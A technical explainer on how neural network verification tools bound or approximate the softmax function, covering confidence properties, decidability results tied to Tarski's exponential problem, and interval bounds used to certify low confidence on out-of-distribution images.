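# Abstracting the softmax function in neural network verification: how bounds on output probabilities affect proofs about confidence

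## Softmax, confidence and reachable outputs

A neural network classifier assigns each input, such as an image or a loan application, to one of a fixed number of classes. It computes a score for each class, and in most classifiers a final step, the softmax function, turns the scores into probabilities. Users commonly read the largest probability as the network's confidence in its answer. Neural network verification tries to prove statements about every output a network can produce from a given set of inputs. Testing cannot settle such statements because the space of possible inputs is effectively infinite, as *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) points out. Most verification tools cannot handle softmax exactly, so they leave it out or replace it with something simpler, usually functions that bound it from below and above. A proof about confidence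 then relies on these bounding functions, and the gap between them and softmax limits which confidence thresholds a tool can prove.

### From logits to probabilities

The scores that go into softmax are the logits. For a network with n classes and logits z_1, …, z_n, softmax gives class i the probability

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_n)).

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, trace the name to "soft" and "argmax", which gives the position of the largest number in a list. They also warn that some authors use the same name for log-sum-exp, the logarithm of the denominator above, which is a smooth approximation of the maximum of the logits.

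The confidence of the network on an input is the largest of the p_i, and the predicted class is the class that has it. Confidence lies between 1/n, when all logits are equal, and 1, which it approaches without reaching. Above 0.5 only one class can be on top, since two such probabilities would add up to more than 1. Take three classes with logits 2.5, 0.5 and -0.5:

| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
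|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.844 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.114 |
| 3 | -0.5 | 0.61 | 0.042 |

The network predicts class 1 with confidence 0.844.

Most arguments about softmax rely on two properties. First, softmax preserves the order of the logits. All classes share the same denominator and the exponential is an increasing function, so a larger logit always receives a larger probability. Anyone who only needs the predicted class can therefore find it from the logits without computing softmax. Second, Gao and Pavel note that the gap between two classes' probabilities is at most half the gap between their logits.

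The other property is that adding the same constant c to every logit changes nothing. Each exp(z_i + c) equals exp(c) times exp(z_i), and the factor exp(c) cancels between numerator and denominator. The logits 12.5, 10.5 and 9.5 give exactly the probabilities in the table. It follows that softmax depends only on differences between logits, which becomes visible on dividing the numerator and the denominator by exp(z_i):

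p_i = 1 / (1 + sum over j ≠ i of exp(z_j - z_i)).

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, build their bounds on this second form, partly because it is numerically more stable. If i is the top class, each difference z_i - z_j is a margin, the lead of the top logit over another logit. In the table the margins are 2 and 3, and 1 / (1 + exp(-2) + exp(-3)) is again 0.844. Conversely, the full list of probabilities fixes every margin, because two sets of logits with the same softmax output can differ only by a constant. *On the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate and convergence rate* (2020), a paper on multi-class logistic regression, proves this result.

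With two classes there is a single margin m, and the confidence is the logistic (sigmoid) function 1 / (1 + exp(-m)). A confidence of 0.9 then corresponds to a margin of log 9, about 2.2. With three classes, a margin of 2.2 over each of the other two gives a confidence of only 0.82, because every other class adds a term to the denominator, even one that has no chance of being predicted.

Multiplying the logits by a constant changes the probabilities, unlike adding a constant to each. Doubling the logits in the table leaves class 1 as the predicted class but raises its confidence from 0.844 to 0.980. The predicted class depends on the signs of the differences between logits and the confidence depends on their sizes, so a proof about the predicted class can establish very little about its confidence.

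### Reachable sets and over-approximation

A verification problem consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a set of acceptable outputs. The property holds if every allowed input leads to an acceptable output. An allowed input that leads to an unacceptable output is a counterexample. Many tools search for a counterexample, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) sets up the problem this way. Such tools answer "sat" when a counterexample exists and "unsat" when none does, so "unsat" means the property holds.

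The reachable set is the set of all outputs that the allowed inputs can produce. If a tool could compute this set exactly, verification would only require checking whether it fits inside the acceptable set. Exact reachable sets require a lot of computation, so many tools compute a larger, simpler set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set. This larger set is called an over-approximation, or an abstraction.

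Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, give a small example. A network has two inputs, x_1 and x_2, each between 0 and 1. Its two hidden neurons compute ReLU(x_1 + x_2) and ReLU(x_1 - x_2), where ReLU(v) = max(0, v), and its output is their sum. When x_1 is the larger input, the output is 2·x_1, and otherwise it is x_1 + x_2. The reachable set is therefore the interval [0, 2].

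The method cannot represent the kink in ReLU at zero. It treats the first neuron exactly, since x_1 + x_2 is never negative. The second neuron's argument, v = x_1 - x_2, runs from -1 to 1, so the method replaces ReLU(v) with any value between v/2 and v/2 + 1, a band that contains the true function. The output can then range from 1.5·x_1 + 0.5·x_2 to that value plus 1, which gives the interval [0, 3].

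In this example, the network's reachable outputs range from 0 to 2, the abstraction allows outputs from 0 to 3, and the property is that no output exceeds a given limit. If the limit is 3.5, every output the abstraction allows is below it, so every real output is too, and the property is proved. If the limit is 1.5, both ranges exceed it and the violation is real. If the limit is 2.5, only the abstraction's range exceeds it. For instance, at x_1 = x_2 = 1 the band allows an output of 3, but the real network outputs 2. A violation that exists in the abstraction but not in the network is called a spurious counterexample.

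A tighter abstraction can remove it. On the interval from -1 to 1, ReLU(v) also lies between v/2 and v/2 + 1/2. Using this narrower band reduces the computed output range to [0, 2.5], which proves that no output exceeds 2.5. Elboher and colleagues describe the general procedure, called refinement, in which the tool makes the abstraction more precise and tries again when a counterexample turns out to be spurious. Greater precision usually takes more computing time. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes this tradeoff for S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid, where an enclosure made of several straight pieces can follow the curve more closely than a single pair of lines but is harder to reason about.

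*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. A method that checks a property only on an over-approximation is sound, because a property that holds for the larger set also holds for the smaller one. It is generally incomplete, as the mark at 2.5 shows. When it fails to prove a property, the network may violate the property or the abstraction may be too loose, and the tool's answer alone may not show which.

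Counterexamples are easier to check than proofs, since anyone can run the network on the input. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers of the field's annual competition ignore the outputs a tool supplies with its counterexample and recompute them from the input in a fixed software environment. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages guessing. A counterexample whose output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns full points, but it does not overturn another tool's claim to have proved the property.

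The tolerance points to a limit of the usual soundness proofs, which treat the network as a function on real numbers. A deployed network computes in floating-point arithmetic, where rounding depends on precision and on the order of operations. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2^24 + 1 - 2^24, which comes out as 0 in single precision and 1 in double. They used such differences to build networks that behave well in theory but badly in a chosen deployment, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed outputs correctly. In the verification literature, "sound" nearly always means sound for the real-number function.

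### Properties about confidence

Verifiers most often check local robustness, which means that the predicted class stays the same for all inputs within distance ε of a given input. This property depends only on which class ranks highest, and softmax preserves the order of the logits, so a verifier can check it on the logits alone. A confidence property compares the network's confidence with a threshold τ, either as part of the requirement or as part of the condition under which the requirement applies.

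The simplest requirement is that confidence never falls below a threshold τ. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, use this requirement, stated for all inputs, as a textbook example of a property that concerns one run of the network at a time. It can rarely be met over a whole input space when τ is above 0.5. If the network is continuous, any path from an input of one class to an input of another includes a point where two classes tie for the highest probability, and confidence there is at most 0.5. The useful version therefore covers only a given region of inputs. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, asked the corresponding reachability question early on: what are the lowest and highest probabilities that a class can receive over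 a given set of inputs?

For inputs unlike anything in the training data, the requirement is instead that confidence never exceeds τ. A system can use low confidence as a signal to call in a human, but this fails if the network is highly confident on such inputs. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, illustrate the problem with a picture of a chimpanzee and classifiers whose ten classes do not include chimpanzees. An ordinary network was overconfident on the picture. A network trained to have low confidence on unrelated images had low confidence on the picture but was overconfident on a slightly altered copy. For one of their own networks, they proved that confidence stays below 22.7% for every image within 0.01 of the original in each pixel value. The lowest possible confidence with ten classes is 10%.

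The third kind of property has the threshold in its condition and requires inputs classified with confidence above τ to keep their class under small changes. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues call this confidence-based global robustness. For every pair of inputs within ε of each other, it requires the same class for both whenever the first has confidence above τ. Without the threshold, only a network that assigns every input the same class could satisfy the requirement, because two inputs on either side of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. The 2026 paper on differential zonotopes adds a weaker, symmetric version, which requires agreement only when both inputs have confidence above τ.

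These properties need different bounds. To prove that confidence stays above τ, a tool needs a lower bound on confidence, and to prove that it stays below τ, it needs an upper bound. The third kind of property also needs an upper bound, because the proof has to cover every input whose real confidence exceeds τ, and an abstraction that underestimates confidence could leave some of those inputs out. A tool that overestimates confidence remains sound, but it checks more inputs than necessary and may report spurious counterexamples among inputs whose real confidence is below τ.

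### A three-class example

Suppose a tool has established that, over some set of inputs, the logits of a three-class network stay within these ranges:

- z_1 in [2, 3]
- z_2 in [0, 1]
- z_3 in [-1, 0]

Wei and colleagues also start from a lower and an upper bound for each logit. The three ranges form a three-dimensional box, in which each logit can take any value in its range independently of the others. The question is whether the confidence in class 1 is at least 0.6 everywhere in the box.

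The first logit is always at least 2 and the other two are at most 1, so the predicted class is always class 1. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalisation of neural networks in the proof language Lean, uses logit ranges like these to certify local robustness without computing a probability.

The confidence claim is harder to prove. At the centre of the box, (2.5, 0.5, -0.5), the confidence p_1 is 0.844, as the table shows. But the box also contains points where the first logit is lower and the others are higher, so the value at the centre is not a lower bound for the whole box. A point with confidence below 0.6 would refute the claim for the box, but it would refute the claim for the network only if some input produces those logits, since the box may be an over-approximation. Proving the claim requires a lower bound on p_1 that holds throughout the box and is tight enough to be at least 0.6.

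## Why verifiers stopped before the softmax layer

The verifiers that appeared from 2017 on could not compute a lower bound on a probability. They translated a ReLU network into linear constraints, which a solver could handle exactly, and stopped at the logits. The logits were enough to answer questions about the predicted class.

### Networks as linear constraints

A constraint-based verifier represents each neuron's input and output as separate variables and writes every layer's weighted sums as linear equations. For a ReLU with input v and output f, either v > 0 and f = v, or v ≤ 0 and f = 0. Both cases are linear, so once the verifier has picked one for every neuron, only linear equations and inequalities remain. The simplex method, a standard linear programming algorithm, then either finds a solution or proves that none exists.

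For the small network from the previous section, with output ReLU(x_1 + x_2) + ReLU(x_1 - x_2) and inputs between 0 and 1, the looser abstraction could not prove that the output never exceeds 2.5. A constraint-based verifier can prove this without approximation. It adds the condition "output > 2.5" and splits on the second neuron. If x_1 ≤ x_2, the output is x_1 + x_2, which is at most 2. If x_1 > x_2, the output is 2·x_1, which is also at most 2. Neither case allows an output above 2.5, so the property holds.

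Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combine a logical search through the cases with simplex, as Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, explains. The alternative is a mixed-integer program, in which some variables may take only whole values. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, use one variable d per neuron, which must be 0 or 1, and a constant M larger than any value the neuron can take:

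- f ≥ v and f ≥ 0
- f ≤ v + M·d
- f ≤ M·(1 - d)

With d = 0 these constraints force f = v, and with d = 1 they force f = 0. The program has a solution exactly when some allowed input leads to the output in question. Lomuscio and Maganti tried this on a network that balances a pole on a cart, with three hidden layers of 16 neurons and two outputs that score a push to either side. They checked whether the correct push could fail to outscore the other by at least 100 anywhere in a range of positions and angles. The solver found no solution, which proves that the raw output for the correct push is at least 100 higher throughout that range.

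In practice, the method is exact only within a small tolerance, because the solver uses floating-point arithmetic and rounding can make a reachable output look unreachable. Lomuscio and Maganti therefore allow small errors between layers and accept a solution if the errors sum to no more than that tolerance, normally one millionth.

The number of cases can double with every neuron whose sign the input constraints leave open. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem itself, verifying ReLU networks, is NP-hard. It is also NP-complete, meaning that whenever a counterexample exists, one is small enough to check quickly, but finding it is as hard as any problem with this feature. Bollig proves the hardness by turning a logical puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to make clauses such as "X_1 or X_2 or X_3" all true at once. For inputs that are 0 or 1, the expression 1 - ReLU(1 - x_1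 - x_2 - x_3) is 0 if all three are 0 and 1 otherwise, so it computes the truth of the clause. Adding up k such expressions gives k only if every clause is true. Since the inputs could also be fractions, the network has an extra output for each input, ReLU(x - 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 - x) - 0.5, which equals 0 only when x is 0 or 1. Deciding whether the network can output k for the sum and 0 for every extra output therefore solves the puzzle.

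*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that the problem remains NP-complete even when no layer has more than four neurons. This does not mean that verification must take exponential time. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, reports that the exponential time hypothesis, which held that logical puzzles of this kind require exponential time, is false. All of these results concern networks without softmax.

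### When softmax can be left out

To prove that class i remains the top prediction, a verifier looks for an input at which another logit z_j is at least z_i. Each such condition is linear, and there are n - 1 of them, one for each other class. Adding softmax would not change the result, since it preserves the order of the logits.

Linear conditions can also be combined. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) show in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* how to turn any logical combination of them into a few extra neurons. For example, -ReLU(-a) - ReLU(-b) is at least 0 exactly when a and b both are. The verifier then only has to check whether a single number can reach 0.

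Some statements about probabilities are linear too. Class i is at least c times as probable as class j exactly when z_i - z_j ≥ log c, however many classes there are, since the two probabilities share a denominator. A threshold on one probability is different. By the formula for p_i in terms of differences between logits, p_i ≥ τ means

sum over j ≠ i of exp(z_j - z_i) ≤ 1/τ - 1.

With two classes the sum has one term, and taking logarithms turns the condition into a single linear constraint on the margin:

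m ≥ log(τ / (1 - τ)).

For τ = 0.9 the right-hand side is log 9 = 2.19722…, which is irrational, so a solver needs a rounded value, and the direction of rounding affects soundness. To prove that confidence is at least 0.9, the verifier should require a margin of 2.1973, slightly above the exact value. If the threshold is in the condition of the property, it should use 2.1972, so that the check covers every input with confidence above 0.9.

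With three or more classes the sum has several terms, and a logarithm no longer separates them. For τ = 0.9 the exponentials may add up to at most 1/9. If the top logit leads both others equally, each margin must be at least 2.89. If one margin is only 2.3, the other must be at least 4.52, and if one is 2.2, the other must be at least 8.09. The boundary between acceptable and unacceptable margins is a curve, and no finite list of linear constraints describes it exactly. Softmax therefore returns with any threshold strictly between 0 and 1 on the probability of a single class, as soon as there are three classes. (For the largest probability, thresholds up to 1/n are trivial.)

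The curve also makes one use of a threshold harder than the other. The margins that give class i a probability of at least τ form a convex region, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. Once the verifier has fixed the ReLU cases, finding a confident input is a convex problem, which solvers handle well. To refute a claim that confidence never falls below τ, a verifier has to search outside the convex region, which is generally harder.

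### What makes softmax hard for these solvers

Case splitting works for ReLU because the function consists of two straight pieces, but no finite number of straight pieces reproduces the exponential exactly. A verifier can approximate it with many short pieces, but each piece adds another case. In *Verisig* (2018), Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues tested two methods on sigmoid networks. One was a mixed-integer program that approximates each sigmoid with linear pieces, and the other was their own tool, Verisig, which treats the sigmoid as the solution of a differential equation. At similar precision, the mixed-integer program was faster on small networks, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while Verisig's grew linearly. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) repeats a 2023 finding that existing verifiers still could not approximate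 S-shaped curves tightly.

Sigmoid takes one number and returns one number, so a tool can bound each neuron separately. Softmax is what Bollig calls a global activation function, meaning that every output depends on every logit. Confidence depends on which logits can be high at the same time, and bounding each logit separately discards that information.

The division in softmax introduces a product of two variables. If S is the sum of the exponentials, then p_i·S = exp(z_i), but linear solvers can multiply a variable only by a constant. Comparing a probability with a fixed threshold τ avoids the problem, because exp(z_i) ≥ τ·S contains no product of two variables. The product returns when the property compares the values of two probabilities, such as the network's confidence before and after a small change to the input.

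Exponentials also cover a huge range. Logits between -10 and 10 have exponentials between 0.000045 and 22,026, and exp(710) overflows in double precision. Programs usually prevent overflow by subtracting the largest logit from every logit first, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, but small terms can still be lost to rounding. If there are two classes with logits 37 apart, the computed confidence is exactly 1. Solver tolerances make this worse. Since exp(-14) is about 0.0000008, a solver that ignores errors below one millionth cannot distinguish a gap of 14 from a gap of 30 by their exponentials.

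### Sigmoid networks and Tarski's exponential problem

Better solvers could ease these difficulties, but a more basic question is whether any algorithm can answer such queries exactly. A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if some algorithm answers each of them correctly in finite time. ReLU queries are decidable because a verifier can check each of the finitely many cases.

For sigmoid-type functions, the question is tied to a problem in mathematical logic. In 1951 Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, order and the usual logical vocabulary, including "for all" and "there exists". He asked whether this remains true if the exponential function is added, a question now known as Tarski's exponential function problem. Isac and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to the decidability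 of verification for networks with the activation functions ReLU, sigmoid, tanh (which is also S-shaped) and NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1).

One direction of the proof is short because y = sigmoid(x) is equivalent to (exp(x) + 1)·y = exp(x), and the other functions have similar translations. These translations turn a verification query into a statement in Tarski's extended arithmetic, so an algorithm for that arithmetic would settle the query. Ivanov and colleagues had already translated sigmoid networks this way.

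The converse assumes a verifier that always answers correctly and uses it to decide statements about exponentials. For this, the activation functions have to supply multiplication and exponentiation, and both come from the logarithm. For x ≥ 1, ln(x) is simply NLReLU(x - 1). For x between 0 and 1, Isac and colleagues run sigmoid and tanh backwards:

- the inverse of sigmoid is ln(x) - ln(1 - x)
- twice the inverse of tanh is ln(1 + x) - ln(1 - x)
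- NLReLU(x) is ln(1 + x)

Subtracting the second from the first and adding the third gives ln(x). Multiplication follows because, for positive numbers, c = a·b exactly when ln(c) = ln(a) + ln(b). Separate cases handle signs and zero.

A gap remains because a verifier only determines whether an input with given properties exists, while Tarski's statements can mix "for all" with "there exists". Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that every formula with exponentials has an equivalent that uses only "there exists", but Isac and colleagues knew of no general method for finding it. They use the function exp(1/(1 + x²)) instead. Angus Macintyre and Wilkie had shown that a method for finding the equivalent exists in this case, and that deciding arithmetic with this function is enough to decide arithmetic with the full exponential function.

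Softmax is not among the four functions, but the easy direction of the proof still applies to it, because p_i·(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_n)) = exp(z_i) is also a statement in Tarski's extended arithmetic. For the converse, the softmax of the two logits x and 0 gives the first class the probability sigmoid(x), and tanh(x) equals 2·sigmoid(2x) - 1. A verifier that accepts softmax anywhere in a network can therefore handle both sigmoid and tanh. That leaves NLReLU, a rare function that Isac and colleagues hoped to remove from their proof. Softmax with three classes can partly replace it. If the first two probabilities are x/2 and 1/2, the first logit minus the second is ln(x), which gives the logarithm for every x between 0 and 1.

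### Schanuel's conjecture

In 1996, Macintyre and Wilkie gave a conditional answer to Tarski's question by proving that real arithmetic with exponentials is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Under the conjecture, if none of n numbers is a sum of rational multiples of the others, then the numbers and their exponentials together include at least n that are algebraically independent, meaning that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients connects them. Applied to 1 and e, the conjecture implies that no such equation connects e and exp(e).

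An algorithm needs this kind of knowledge to tell when two numbers are exactly equal, because computing digits can only prove that they differ. The conjecture limits which equalities can hold between expressions with exponentials. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, recall that Macintyre and Wilkie proved decidability equivalent to a weak form of the conjecture, so a positive answer to Tarski's question would prove that form.

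The question was still open in late 2026. Berarducci and Gallinaro found a simple set of axioms that implies every true statement of the arithmetic, assuming Schanuel's conjecture holds for real numbers. Two papers from October 2026, *Transcending Algebraic Geometry* and Kojelis and Lutz's *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture*, describe the conjecture as unsolved. In November, Bournez and colleagues wrote that exact verification with smooth activation functions depends on contested hypotheses. *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers* (2025) lists progress on several special cases, including a procedure for statements that apply a function such as the exponential only once, to a single variable.

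### Softmax as the last layer

None of this rules out an exact algorithm for the most common case, a ReLU network with one softmax at the end. Take a network with a single input x between 0 and 1 and the logits x, 0 and 1 - x. The condition p_1 ≥ τ is

exp(x) ≥ τ·(exp(x) + 1 + exp(1 - x)).

Writing u for exp(x) and multiplying by u gives

u² ≥ τ·(u² + u + e), with u between 1 and e.

The exponential function has disappeared, and only the constant e remains. The same substitution works in general if the weights and limits are rational. Within each combination of ReLU cases, the logits are linear in the inputs. Replacing every input x_k by exp(x_k/N), for a suitable whole number N, therefore turns all the constraints into polynomial ones with rational powers of e as coefficients. Tarski's original algorithm reduces the problem to finding the signs of finitely many polynomials in one such power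 of e. By a nineteenth-century theorem of Lindemann and Weierstrass, no nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients is zero at that number, so computing enough digits always determines the sign.

Ivanov and colleagues use a similar substitution to prove that sigmoid networks with one hidden layer are decidable. Their theorem assumes that the exponential of each bias (the constant added to a neuron's weighted sum) is rational, which is false for every nonzero rational bias. Treating powers of e as known constants, as above, makes the assumption unnecessary.

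The open problem therefore concerns networks in which exponentials feed into other exponentials, such as those with several sigmoid layers or transformers with softmax in their attention layers. For a final softmax, the obstacle is running time, because general methods for real arithmetic can take doubly exponential time and a verifier would have to run them on every combination of ReLU cases.

### Deciding up to a tolerance

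Exact ties stop mattering if the verifier is allowed a small error. Ivanov and colleagues use this idea, called δ-decidability, for Verisig. A problem that may be undecidable as stated becomes decidable once every constraint is loosened by a small rational number δ. Their argument covers sigmoid networks of any depth and does not need Schanuel's conjecture.

Bournez and colleagues define a version for networks. The verifier must answer "yes" if some output comes within δ of the forbidden set, and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. In between, either answer is acceptable. Suppose the output is a single probability, values up to 0.9 are forbidden, and δ is 0.001. The verifier must then report a violation if the probability can fall to 0.901 and must report none if it always stays above 0.902. A "no" is still a proof that no output is forbidden, because any real violation requires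 a "yes". A "yes" may be a false alarm, but it does show that the probability can fall to 0.902 or lower.

The relaxation matters little to a user with a threshold of 0.9, but it makes a large difference in theory. Bournez and colleagues prove that the relaxed problem is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions, as is exact verification of ReLU networks. Their theorem covers only functions that act on one neuron at a time, so it does not include softmax. The relaxed problem is still decidable for softmax, because an algorithm can compute softmax to any precision and a small change in the logits changes the probabilities only slightly.

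### Softmax support in current verifiers

The common query format, VNN-LIB, uses linear inequalities to describe the allowed inputs and the outputs in question. With three or more classes, a confidence threshold fits this format only if the network includes softmax, which makes p_i ≥ τ a linear condition on an output but requires the tool to process the softmax layer. If the network ends at the logits, the condition is nonlinear, and linear inequalities can only approximate it.

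Bournez and colleagues name Reluplex, Marabou and α,β-CROWN as complete verifiers for queries in this format, but these tools are complete only for piecewise linear networks. In 2023, Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm guaranteed to finish with a correct answer on networks with smooth activation functions. A tool that handles softmax by bounding it can be sound but is generally incomplete.

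Verification tools have replaced softmax in different ways. For their work on global robustness, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues gave Marabou a piecewise linear approximation of softmax, so Marabou's answers apply to the real function only up to the approximation error. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) built VeryDiff, a tool that checks whether removing some of a network's weights changes its behavior. VeryDiff computes sets that provably contain the outputs of both ReLU networks and the difference between them, and it uses a linear approximation of softmax for the confidence condition. This approximation is simpler than the earlier one used with Marabou, and Teuber and colleagues prove that it is always more precise. On equivalence queries with a confidence condition, VeryDiff certified 327% more cases than α,β-CROWN. Much of that lead may come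 from tracking the difference between the two networks directly, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the softmax approximation.

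## Interval, linear and convex bounds on output probabilities

A verification tool that keeps the softmax layer needs bounds on the layer's outputs. The simplest are a lower and an upper number for each probability, computed from the ranges of the logits. Later work replaced these numbers with functions of the logits, first linear and then curved. The functions follow softmax more closely, but verification takes longer with the curved ones.

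### The interval bound

Suppose each logit z_j can take any value from l_j to u_j, independently of the others. Since p_1 depends only on the differences z_j - z_1 and falls when any of them grows, raising z_1 always raises p_1, and raising any other logit always lowers it. So p_1 is lowest when z_1 is at the bottom of its range and every other logit is at the top, and highest at the opposite corner of the box:

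- lowest p_1 = 1 / (1 + sum over j ≠ 1 of exp(u_j - l_1))
- highest p_1 = 1 / (1 + sum over j ≠ 1 of exp(l_j - u_1))

Both corners belong to the box, so softmax takes both values, and any narrower interval would exclude at least one of them. This interval is therefore the tightest possible for independent logit ranges.

In the three-class example, with z_1 in [2, 3], z_2 in [0, 1] and z_3 in [-1, 0], confidence in class 1 ranges from 1 / (1 + exp(-1) + exp(-2)) = 0.665 at the corner (2, 1, 0) to 0.936 at the corner (3, 0, -1). This proves the claim that confidence is at least 0.6 throughout the box. A claim of at least 0.7 would fail at (2, 1, 0).

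A tool can often get tighter bounds on the probabilities by bounding the differences between logits directly. Suppose a network has two logits, z_1 = 3h and z_2 = 2h, where h is a hidden neuron with values from 0 to 1. Their separate ranges, [0, 3] and [0, 2], allow p_1 to be between 0.119 and 0.953. But z_2 - z_1 is -h, which lies between -1 and 0, so p_1 lies between 0.5 and 0.731. This takes almost no extra computation, because the tool only has to subtract the weights of one logit from those of the other before it computes a range.

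### Certifying low confidence on unfamiliar images

Bitterwolf and colleagues used the interval bound on differences to prove that confidence stays low around images that belong to none of a network's classes. They computed the upper bound for every class and took the largest. The ranges of the hidden neurons came from interval bound propagation, which passes a lower and an upper limit through the network layer by layer. It computes the upper limit of a weighted sum by combining upper limits where the weights are positive and lower limits where they are negative. This takes about as much computation as running the network normally.

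The ranges widen with every layer, and in an ordinary network they become too wide to be useful. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore trained networks to have a low confidence bound. Minimising the interval bound caused numerical problems because the bounds on the logit differences were very large early in training, so they used a looser bound. If M is the largest upper bound on any difference between two logits, then every term in the denominator is at least exp(-M), so confidence is at most exp(M)/n. With ten classes and M = 0.5, this bound is 0.165, while the interval bound is 0.155 if every difference can reach 0.5. They minimised log(M²/2 + 1) so that very large values of M would not dominate.

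They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the percentage of pairs in which a familiar image gets higher confidence than an unfamiliar one. For the guaranteed AUC, they replaced the confidence of each unfamiliar image with its proved upper bound over all changes of at most ε per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their method, called GOOD, can apply the bound to all the unfamiliar training images or only to the easier ones:

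| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | ε | Training | Accuracy | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-100 photos | 0.03 | Ordinary | 95.5% | 0% |
| | | | GOOD, all images | 96.3% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photos | CIFAR-100 photos | 0.01 | Ordinary | 90.1% | 0% |
| | | | GOOD, easiest 80% | 90.1% | 42.3% |
| | | | GOOD, all images | 90.1% | 54.2% |
| Digits (MNIST) | Letters (EMNIST) | 0.3 | Ordinary | 99.4% | 0% |
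| | | | GOOD, all images | 98.7% | 3.3% |

The guarantees reduced accuracy only slightly. By comparison, Bitterwolf and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 network, certified for local robustness with interval bounds at a slightly smaller ε, that reached only 71.2% accuracy. But applying the bound to all the unfamiliar training images reduced the ordinary AUC on CIFAR-100 from 84.3% to 70.0%, probably because that training set still contained pictures of CIFAR-10 classes. Leaving out the hardest 20% raised it to 85.6%.

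A guaranteed AUC of 0% depends as much on the bound as on the network. One CIFAR-10 network, trained against attacks that raise confidence, kept an AUC of 74.5% on CIFAR-100 under the strongest attacks tried, but its guaranteed AUC was 0%. Its true worst-case AUC lies somewhere between the two. Most of the looseness in the bound comes from the hidden layers rather than the softmax step, because that step is exact whenever the logits can vary independently. The GOOD network had an average confidence of 27.1% on the letters and 98.4% on digits, but almost none of this separation could be proved at an ε as large as 0.3.

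A follow-up, *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), reports certified upper bounds on confidence with almost no loss in accuracy or ordinary out-of-distribution detection. Its method also makes confidence fall as inputs move far from the training data.

### Random networks and noisy inputs

Some networks are random. A Bayesian neural network draws its weights from a probability distribution, and a network with Monte Carlo dropout switches off random neurons on each run. In both cases the prediction is the average of the softmax outputs over many runs. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) formulates confidence properties for such networks. One specification requires the expected probability of every class to stay below τ on an unfamiliar image, for every noise distribution in a given family. The property that Bitterwolf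 and colleagues certified is the special case without randomness.

The average has to be over probabilities, since averaging the logits gives a different answer. If two equally likely runs of a two-class network have logit margins of 0 and 4, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.982, which average 0.741. The average margin is 2, which would give a probability of 0.881.

Berrada and colleagues bound the expected probability by splitting the network into layers and using a function at each boundary to penalise any mismatch between one layer's output and the next layer's input. Every choice of penalty functions gives a valid upper bound, so the method can search for a choice that makes the bound low. At the softmax layer, it has to maximise a weighted sum of probabilities minus a linear penalty. When there are few classes, it can solve this problem exactly.

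Their networks had no special training to make them verifiable. For a dropout network with 11.8 million neurons, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against CIFAR-100, ordinary bound propagation guaranteed an AUC of 0% at ε = 0.001. The penalty method guaranteed 29.5%, and attacks reduced the AUC only to 67.4%. The penalty method added a median of 49 seconds to the 372 seconds that the ordinary bounds took. A second experiment used a non-random network with noisy inputs. The guaranteed AUC was 5.4% when the only assumption was that the noise stayed within 0.04 of zero, and 23.2% with an additional limit on how often large noise occurs. Using that limit took about 13 more minutes of computation.

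These guarantees require bounded weights and noise. Berrada and colleagues therefore truncate the normal distributions in their Bayesian networks at three standard deviations, and their results apply to the truncated networks.

### Linear bounds

An interval gives the lowest value of p_1 but not the logits that produce it. Suppose a three-class network has logits z_1 = 2, z_2 = h and z_3 = -h, with h between 0 and 1. The differences z_2 - z_1 and z_3 - z_1 lie in [-2, -1] and [-3, -2], so interval bounds on the differences give a lower bound of 0.665 on p_1. That value requires both z_2 = 1 and z_3 = 0, which no h produces. The real minimum is 0.705, at h = 1. To prove that confidence is at least 0.7, a tool needs a lower bound on p_1 that changes with the logits.

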